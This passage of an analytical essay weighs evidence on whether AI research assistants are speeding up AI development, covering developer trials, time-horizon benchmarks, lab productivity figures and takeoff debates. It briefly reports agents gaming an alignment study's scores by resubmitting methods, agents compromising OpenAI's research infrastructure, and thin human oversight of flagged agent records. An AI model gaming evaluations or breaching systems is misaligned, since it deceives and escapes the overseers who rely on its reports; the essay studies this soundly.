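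Eth and Davidson considered the months needed to train new systems and the cost of experiments, and found possible workarounds that could still allow a runaway loop. Lifland suggests that laboratories with vast amounts of AI labour would move to kinds of research that need fewer chips, and might also get more out of each experiment. He assumes that a top researcher's experiments are worth about four times as much as those of a median researcher in the same laboratory. If AI made all the choices with a top researcher's research taste, research could become several times more productive without any new chips, and taste better than any person's would add more.

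These workarounds may help with only some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to contribute most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making an existing model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of model. If a system's running costs have two equal parts and AI can improve only one of them, making that part a hundred times cheaper doesn't quite double the efficiency of the whole. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold. Progress would then accelerate for a while and stall until AI can help with the other part, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

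Laboratories could narrow the range by publishing how they use their computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. They found no public data on how much computing power laboratories use to run AI systems as researchers, or how fast that amount is growing. They also doubt that anyone knows the right formula for combining people, AI and experiments, because it depends on how human and AI abilities differ. For now, a forecaster can defend either the 3-fold or the 30-fold gain in the table, and the two imply very different intervals.

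## What experiments and tests of research assistants have found

Models of partial automation require an estimate of how much an assistant speeds up the people who use it. The most direct way to measure this is to randomly allow AI on some tasks and forbid it on others. METR has done this twice with software developers. The developers' work resembles only part of AI research, but it is the part for which the AI Futures Project needs a speed-up estimate.

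### Developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which used the AI tools of February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with two of Anthropic's Claude models.

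The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, such as the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' experience with AI tools.

People can therefore adopt an assistant and believe it is helping when it is slowing them down. If we rely on users' impressions to date the start of the interval between useful assistants and automated AI research, we may date it too early.

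In August 2025, METR began a follow-up study with newer AI tools (METR, 2026). Its 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

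METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

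This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose every task takes an hour by hand and AI halves the time for one task in three. AI then saves a sixth of the total time, but if developers keep those tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound for this reason.

A reanalysis of the data gives some support to this view. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall and a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. Developers could therefore partly predict which tasks would benefit, so the tasks they held back probably had larger gains too. Even 12% is far below the speed-ups people usually claim. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, and METR's own staff, who knew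 about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work.

### Tests against human time

Testers who choose their own tasks don't have to rely on what developers disclose. RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, sets seven research-engineering problems in machine learning and compares AI agents with human experts under the same time limits. The agents quickly produced good first attempts and did better than the experts when both had little time, but the experts gained more from extra hours and did better when both had a lot.

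That pattern no longer holds for every problem with a clear score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent tests in which agents beat expert human performance, including one on training small language models and one on using a weaker model to train a stronger one.

METR now includes RE-Bench problems in the larger collection of tasks it uses to measure models' time horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the collection has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled people to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length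 at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

The people who set these times had little background on the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need less. Agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the AI works.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in May 2026.

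| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | added May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. Remeasuring models on a larger set of tasks in January lowered METR's (2026) estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The choice of tasks alone can therefore change the apparent pace by about a fifth.

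Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon don't necessarily mean equal improvements in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks become only slightly harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was within the 2-to-30-minute range.

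METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. But the strongest models solve some of its hardest tasks, so a few successes or failures determine the result. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR also lacks reliable human times for some tasks and uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks instead. An estimate of 40 hours would therefore be poor evidence that a model was better than one with an estimate of 20.

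### From half the time to most of the time

A laboratory that wants to leave an assistant unattended needs it to succeed much more than half the time. According to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR originally measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%, which is 5.5 times shorter.

If a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be only 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon. The actual gap is larger partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. Running it again doesn't help with the tasks it always fails, but a researcher who learns which tasks those are can use it quite reliably on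 others.

METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, so we can convert this gap into calendar time. A factor of 5.5 is about two and a half doublings. At 131 days per doubling, AI would need about ten and a half months to go from succeeding half the time at tasks of a given length to succeeding 80% of the time. The full interval between a useful assistant and automated research is longer, because even 80% is too low for work that nobody checks.

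### Research with a clear score

Anthropic tests its models on speeding up the code that trains a small language model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made this code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. The speed-up therefore doubled roughly every 2.7 months, faster than the time horizon did.

But this doesn't mean that Mythos Preview could make Anthropic's own training runs 52 times as fast. If the calculation and the hardware stay the same, a 52-fold gain is possible only when the original code uses less than 2% of what the hardware can do. The test also tells the model what to improve and lets it measure every attempt. It doesn't require the model to decide whether the training run is worth doing or what to conclude from it.

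Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this type of narrow ability from broad ability across many kinds of work. They warn that AI could get much better at optimising AI-research benchmarks without improving as much at other work.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger test in which AI did more of the research. Claude Opus 4.8 worked as an automated alignment researcher, looking for ways to train small models not to misbehave. The test covered ten kinds of misbehavior, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with users' mistakes.

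Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a method, wrote the code and trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It combined these fractions so that the total was zero if the method failed to improve the score on even one benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions. On all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved on the original model in a benchmark the agents didn't know about.

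Twenty-eight experienced alignment researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues estimate an agent's model costs at about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the chips for training. Paying a researcher for eight hours would cost $1,200.

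The researchers were at a serious disadvantage because they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be well above average. Chen and colleagues therefore see this as evidence that AI can find promising methods at a scale people can't match, with people choosing the benchmarks beforehand and refining the methods afterwards. They don't treat it as a direct comparison of people and AI.

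In another test, 30 runs started from a researcher's idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results. At least on problems with a good way to score results, human guidance about where to start may already be unnecessary.

A smaller experiment comes closer to AI improving its successor, because a weaker model did a useful part of the work of building a stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 could only create data, not new training methods, and the audit covered only the ten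 chosen problems.

The agents also cheated occasionally. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. No flagged method became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

### Research without a clear score

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the harder task of answering the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model that works with tables. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and web access.

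The AI research assistants handled all the engineering. They also reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the study's co-authors who answered a survey beforehand expected the assistants to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents' early ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and identified many of the faults the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

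Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software for running the agent. The new agent found better data and spent its whole model budget in just over two days, but it had many of the same weaknesses, so the failures are less likely to have come from one company's model or one set of tools.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the answers. Some of the team's leading members already doubted that runaway self-improvement was imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and their interpretation of the results. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do AI research. An assistant can also speed up a project without being able to write a good paper on its own. The team found a few of the agents' minor results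 interesting.

The main runs in the study by Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that beat the researchers' one-shot ideas in the alignment study, so a difference between models can't explain the different results. The agents in the alignment study got a score after every training run, while those in the Kirgis study had to judge for themselves whether an approach was worth continuing.

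It is still unclear how quickly the remaining weakness could disappear. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, laboratories could train models on the reviewers' scores, much as they train them on whether code works. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether their AI reviewer can do this, because it rejected two bad papers but might have rejected good ones too.

METR's latest tests, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggest that the problem was not yet solved in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful.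 In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Some abilities nevertheless kept improving exponentially.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) worry more about convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice than about bad papers that experts reject, which waste little more than a laboratory's time. Unnoticed errors could lead a laboratory to believe that its assistants had made a new system safe when they hadn't, even if the assistants weren't trying to deceive anyone.

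### From tests to a laboratory's work

METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that probably favour AI. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a program can score them all automatically, that none requires dealing with other agents, and that few penalise mistakes or limit resources. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since the agents that failed to write a good paper did manage the engineering, much as their results on engineering tests would suggest. But the task lengths in hours that METR reports don't carry over directly to ordinary work.

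OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of real research tasks at the company that agents completed on their own rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that seems finished can still need substantial correction.

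Fitting a curve like METR's to the two figures for each month gives a rough time horizon for this work.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% values lie far outside them, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But the same data can suggest a very different pace depending on the success rate used. At 50% success, the horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's long-run trend, while at 80% it hardly grows. Naam similarly finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's graph predict.

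One likely reason is that success depends a lot on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An average over such different tasks can stay below 80% even when the tasks are short. So agents can learn to finish more long tasks without becoming reliable at everything a researcher does.

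Even at a 50% success rate, the time horizon on OpenAI's work in October was far below the 12 hours that METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. So a laboratory that relied on METR's figure would hand too much work to AI.

These results fit Christiano's expectation that AI will be mediocre at research before it is great at it. Over about three years and many intermediate models, the tasks assistants could do grew from a few minutes long to several hours. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which strengthened the impression that progress was accelerating, only doubled the previous leader's estimated task length. An interval of five days between weaker assistants and automated AI research would require a sharp break from these trends.

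But the trends cover work that people can specify and check, and research also depends on choosing questions and recognising when an approach has failed. Nobody has a comparable series of measurements for these abilities, so nobody can yet extrapolate how long AI will take to acquire them. If people are needed only for these abilities, the final stage before automated research could be much shorter than the years of steady progress leading up to it.

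## What deployed assistants have done at firms and AI laboratories

After an AI research assistant finishes a task in a working organisation, somebody still has to check the result, combine it with other people's work and decide whether to use it. Tests of assistants leave out these later steps. Records from software companies show how much of a gain in writing code remains after them. AI laboratories also publish figures about their own assistants, but most describe the earlier steps.

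### From code to finished software

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, and merging adds them to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

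Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. But some of the rise might have happened without AI. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI increased pull requests per developer by 46%. Two other methods, which compare each AI user only with developers who had not yet started using AI, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither of them statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these two methods understate a gain that grows with use.

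Developers produced about 12% more when they first started using AI and about twice as much after nine months, so a short trial like the one by Becker and colleagues would miss most of the effect. It is unclear how much of the later gain came from practice and how much from better models, because new models arrived as developers used AI more. When He and colleagues tested an invented release date in August 2025, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real releases.

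The company was unusually favourable to AI. It set no limit on developers' AI spending, and monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Even there, AI had a small and uncertain effect in code projects started before 2022. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

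The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having people review less. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated reviewers covered 84%, up from 19%.

The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, though that measure does not count faults that appear later. In the simple formula for partial automation, research speeds up as the human share of the work shrinks. This company's experience shows that the human share can shrink because people stop doing some of the work, even if nobody has established that AI does it equally well.

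Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gains further. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. They distinguished tools that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. The figures below compare the output of developers who had adopted all three with that of developers who had adopted none.

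| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

The last row slightly exaggerates the loss. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents can't release software. If those agents are excluded, commits rise by 140%, which is the fair figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases.

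The gain shrinks again when the software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but use of new apps during their first three months did not increase in any of the four. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the human work needed at later stages. They estimate that AI-written code is a very poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. This corresponds to a ρ of −3 in the formula for combining labour and computing power, far below the −0.5 that Davidson used for research. If code and human effort mattered equally to begin with, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. This limit disappears once AI can also do the next stage, which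 may be why pull requests rose almost as much as commits.

The app figures are weak evidence about AI research, because a laboratory doesn't have to persuade the public to download its research code. The earlier stages are more relevant, because a laboratory also has to review code, combine it with other changes and decide which changes go into the next model. If people still do those steps, a large increase in code should produce a much smaller increase in finished improvements.

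### What the laboratories count

The best-known figure from an AI laboratory is the share of code that AI writes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before Claude Code launched in February 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

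These figures suggest that much of Claude's code adds to what engineers write rather than replacing it. If code output is eight times what it was in 2024 and people write a fifth of it, they write 1.6 times as much code as they did then. So we can't conclude that Claude has taken over four-fifths of the work that engineers used to do. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

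Coding is also only part of research. If it takes 30 days of a 100-day project, cutting coding time by 80% makes the project only 1.3 times as fast.

Anthropic later introduced a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls leading, AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

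Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* instead gives a starting share of 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4 in August, and none was at level 5. Anthropic estimated these shares from internal records, including workplace chat messages on Slack. Anthropic notes in its September post about the index that its models made the ratings.

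The index can rise much faster than research speeds up. If a researcher who used to give an assistant four instructions per task now gives one, the tasks might move from level 3 to level 4. That would raise the index sharply, even though the researcher saves only a few minutes per task. Similarly, a small improvement in per-digit accuracy can greatly raise scores on arithmetic tests that count an answer only if every digit is right.

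We can estimate a rough gain in labour productivity from the August figures if we assume that the 26% of work Claude leads takes no human time and that another 10% is as slow as before. If AI makes people 1.2 times as fast at the remaining 64%, they get through all the work 1.6 times as fast; if it makes them twice as fast at that part, the overall gain is 2.4 times. We can't tell from the index which of these is closer.

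In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had already told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

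OpenAI's researchers use their assistants heavily. At the start of 2026, the median researcher by use relied only modestly on coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model time a day, and agents across the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. The agents did not necessarily do three times as much work as people, because several agents may try the same thing, and an agent that runs for eight hours may produce nothing useful.

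In the six months to July, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. So a laboratory can have a research intern by this definition and still depend on people for the parts of research that the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did badly.

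OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures of activity have. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, for example, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. Naam's analysis found that the length of OpenAI's own tasks that agents complete 80% of the time had grown slowly, so heavier use does not necessarily mean greater reliability.

### Who judges success

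OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI to judge whether their assistants succeeded. OpenAI uses an AI classifier and leaves tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success rates. At Anthropic, a Claude model reviews records of staff working with Claude Code and counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

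An AI judge may miss the mistakes that a similar AI makes. The success rate also depends on which tasks staff give the assistant. Staff who learn what it does well will give it more of those tasks, and its success rate will rise even if the model stays the same. If they give a better model harder tasks, the success rate may hardly change even though the model has improved a lot. Both companies sort tasks by difficulty, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

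Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement on real work. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took what turned out to be a detour. It gave other Claude models the record up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) made the better choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) 64% of the time.

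Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so 51% doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 had matched human judgement. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because every model was tested on the same moments. It suggests that AI is gradually improving at one part of research judgement, choosing the next step in an investigation, though this is easier than deciding which investigation to start.

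### From a person's output to research progress

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower but found it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their main work several times faster.

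There are good reasons to discount such answers. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time when it had slowed them down. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the number of respondents, the coarseness of the questions and how Anthropic had framed them. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it, the stage Christiano predicted.

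People can also estimate the labour saved correctly and still overstate its value. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had left it undone because it wasn't worth four years of an engineer's time, so Claude didn't save the company four years. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in its poll by asking only about projects that staff would have taken on regardless.

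When heavy users of AI report the largest gains, AI may not be the only cause. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the developers who used AI most also increased their output most. AI may have made them more productive, but they may also have used it more because productive people have more work to give it.

Even if the fourfold figure were exactly right and applied to everyone who does research, research output would rise less than fourfold, because experiments also need chips. The table shows how much output would rise with the same number of chips, using both ends of Kwa's range for the exponent on labour and a more optimistic 0.5, which corresponds to a ρ of zero.

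| Gain in what each person gets done | Research output, power 0.1 | Research output, power 0.35 | Research output, power 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.46 times (He and colleagues' main estimate) | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| 2 times | 1.07 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's poll) | 1.15 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| 8 times (lines of code at Anthropic) | 1.23 | 2.07 | 2.83 |

If half of AI progress comes from new chips on a fixed schedule, the fourfold row implies a research speed-up of only 1.07 to 1.5 times. A researcher at Anthropic could therefore honestly report a fourfold gain even if AI assistance had only slightly sped up AI progress at the company.

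Cunningham and colleagues use these reported gains to calculate that feedback is too weak to make acceleration self-sustaining. If the reports overstate the gains, the feedback is even weaker than they calculated.

### Bottlenecks inside the laboratories

As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company in the study by He and colleagues had the same problem, and Anthropic has responded in a similar way, by having Claude read every proposed change before it joins the shared code. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its public website.

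People supervise only a small part of what the assistants do. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. One automated monitor checks each action beforehand, and another reviews the records afterwards. Mint reports that the second monitor flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and that people see about 50 of them. If people had to read all the flagged records, supervision would take up most of the time the agents save.

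Assistants have also interrupted research. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a system it used for training, brought it back with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August, after signs that its new model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run it. The computing power used for Astra experiments fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models.

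These interruptions slightly lengthened the stage of weaker assistants. A laboratory may have to slow down because it can't control its assistants, even when they would speed up its research, and the models of partial automation leave this out. But the shift to other AI models suggests that restrictions on one system delay research less than they appear to.

### Whether this is the stage Christiano predicted

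The changes recorded at the laboratories look like the start of the gradual speed-up that Christiano expected. AI went from writing a few percent of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in about fifteen months, while people continued to choose the goals. Anthropic released several generations of models in that time, and each did more of the work.

In Yudkowsky's sketch of a company whose AI helps with its experiments, this stage lasts one or two rounds of development. It has already lasted longer than that, and both laboratories have described it publicly. He offered the sketch only as a possibility, so its failure to come true doesn't refute his view.

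The record is weaker evidence about the length of the interval than it first appears, because it doesn't establish whether the interval has begun. If the interval starts at a research speed-up of 1.1, the fourfold gain reported in Anthropic's poll might mean that it began by March 2026, which would already rule out an interval of five days. But under the least favourable assumption in the table, even a fourfold gain produces a speed-up of only 1.07. Yudkowsky could then argue that the interval hasn't begun, because assistants have changed how researchers work but haven't yet changed the pace of AI progress much.

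Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views lead to similar expectations for these years, since both allow for weak assistants that improve from one model to the next. Yudkowsky also expects human bottlenecks to absorb most of the effect on the wider world, and the figures for software releases and app use fit that well. Christiano can reply that effects should be small while the research speed-up is small. Someone who was undecided between them in 2021 should therefore not move far toward either view because of this record.

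This evidence bears more directly on Yudkowsky's suggestion that a laboratory might leave a powerful prototype unused. OpenAI's researchers went from modest to daily use of agents in about eight months, and Anthropic runs tens of thousands of agents at a time. Such heavy use leaves less unused ability to release all at once, as Christiano's argument from competition predicts. But some unused ability must remain if developers elsewhere needed nine months of practice to double their output.

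Outsiders know about laboratories' use of weaker research assistants mainly because the companies chose to publish their figures. Nobody could work out from public data on software releases and app use that Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research. OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to track and publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Without such a law, a laboratory whose assistants began to speed up research much more could stop reporting.

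## Whether AI progress has quickened, and how strong the feedback is now

If research assistants were speeding up AI research a lot, new models should be improving faster than they did before the assistants existed. Records of code output and staff productivity can't show whether this is happening, because gains inside a laboratory may not carry over to the next model. Comparing the models over several years is a better test.

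### A common scale for models

No single benchmark works well for the whole period, because early models fail almost all of a hard test and later models get almost all of an easy one right. Epoch AI therefore combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one index, described in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The method estimates test difficulty and model ability together, much as an examiner can compare two pupils who took different exams if enough other pupils took both.

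The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that training a model with ten times as much computing power raises its score by about 15 points. A straight line on this index therefore represents exponential growth in effective compute. Rising by 14 points a year is like multiplying effective compute almost ninefold every year.

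Progress on the index sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also estimates a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

The pace has barely changed since then. The record rose by 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5, and by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Both rates are just under 15 points a year.

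Rates measured over shorter periods are misleading. The record rose at 18 points a year between December 2025 and April 2026, then by less than one point in the next three months. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch changed the index's statistical method that month, so newer scores may not be exactly comparable with these figures.

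### Why assistants are a doubtful cause

AI progress sped up too early for research assistants to explain it. Claude Code launched in February 2025, almost a year after the pace changed, and the developers in METR's first trial were still slower with AI in the months after the launch. Over the following year Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code, but the index kept rising at the same rate.

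Reasoning models fit the dates much better. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. For each of the three, the best description was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

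Several things changed in those months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so Epoch can't isolate one cause. Epoch found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, a setting that laboratories had not focused on in training. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

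Ordinary growth in inputs can account for the present pace of progress without any help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. On Epoch's scale, the growth in compute adds about 9 or 10 points a year and better algorithms add about 7, which together slightly exceed the observed rise. But this is weak evidence against a contribution from AI, because the estimate for algorithms includes any improvements that AI helped to find, and estimates of training compute since 2024 are poor.

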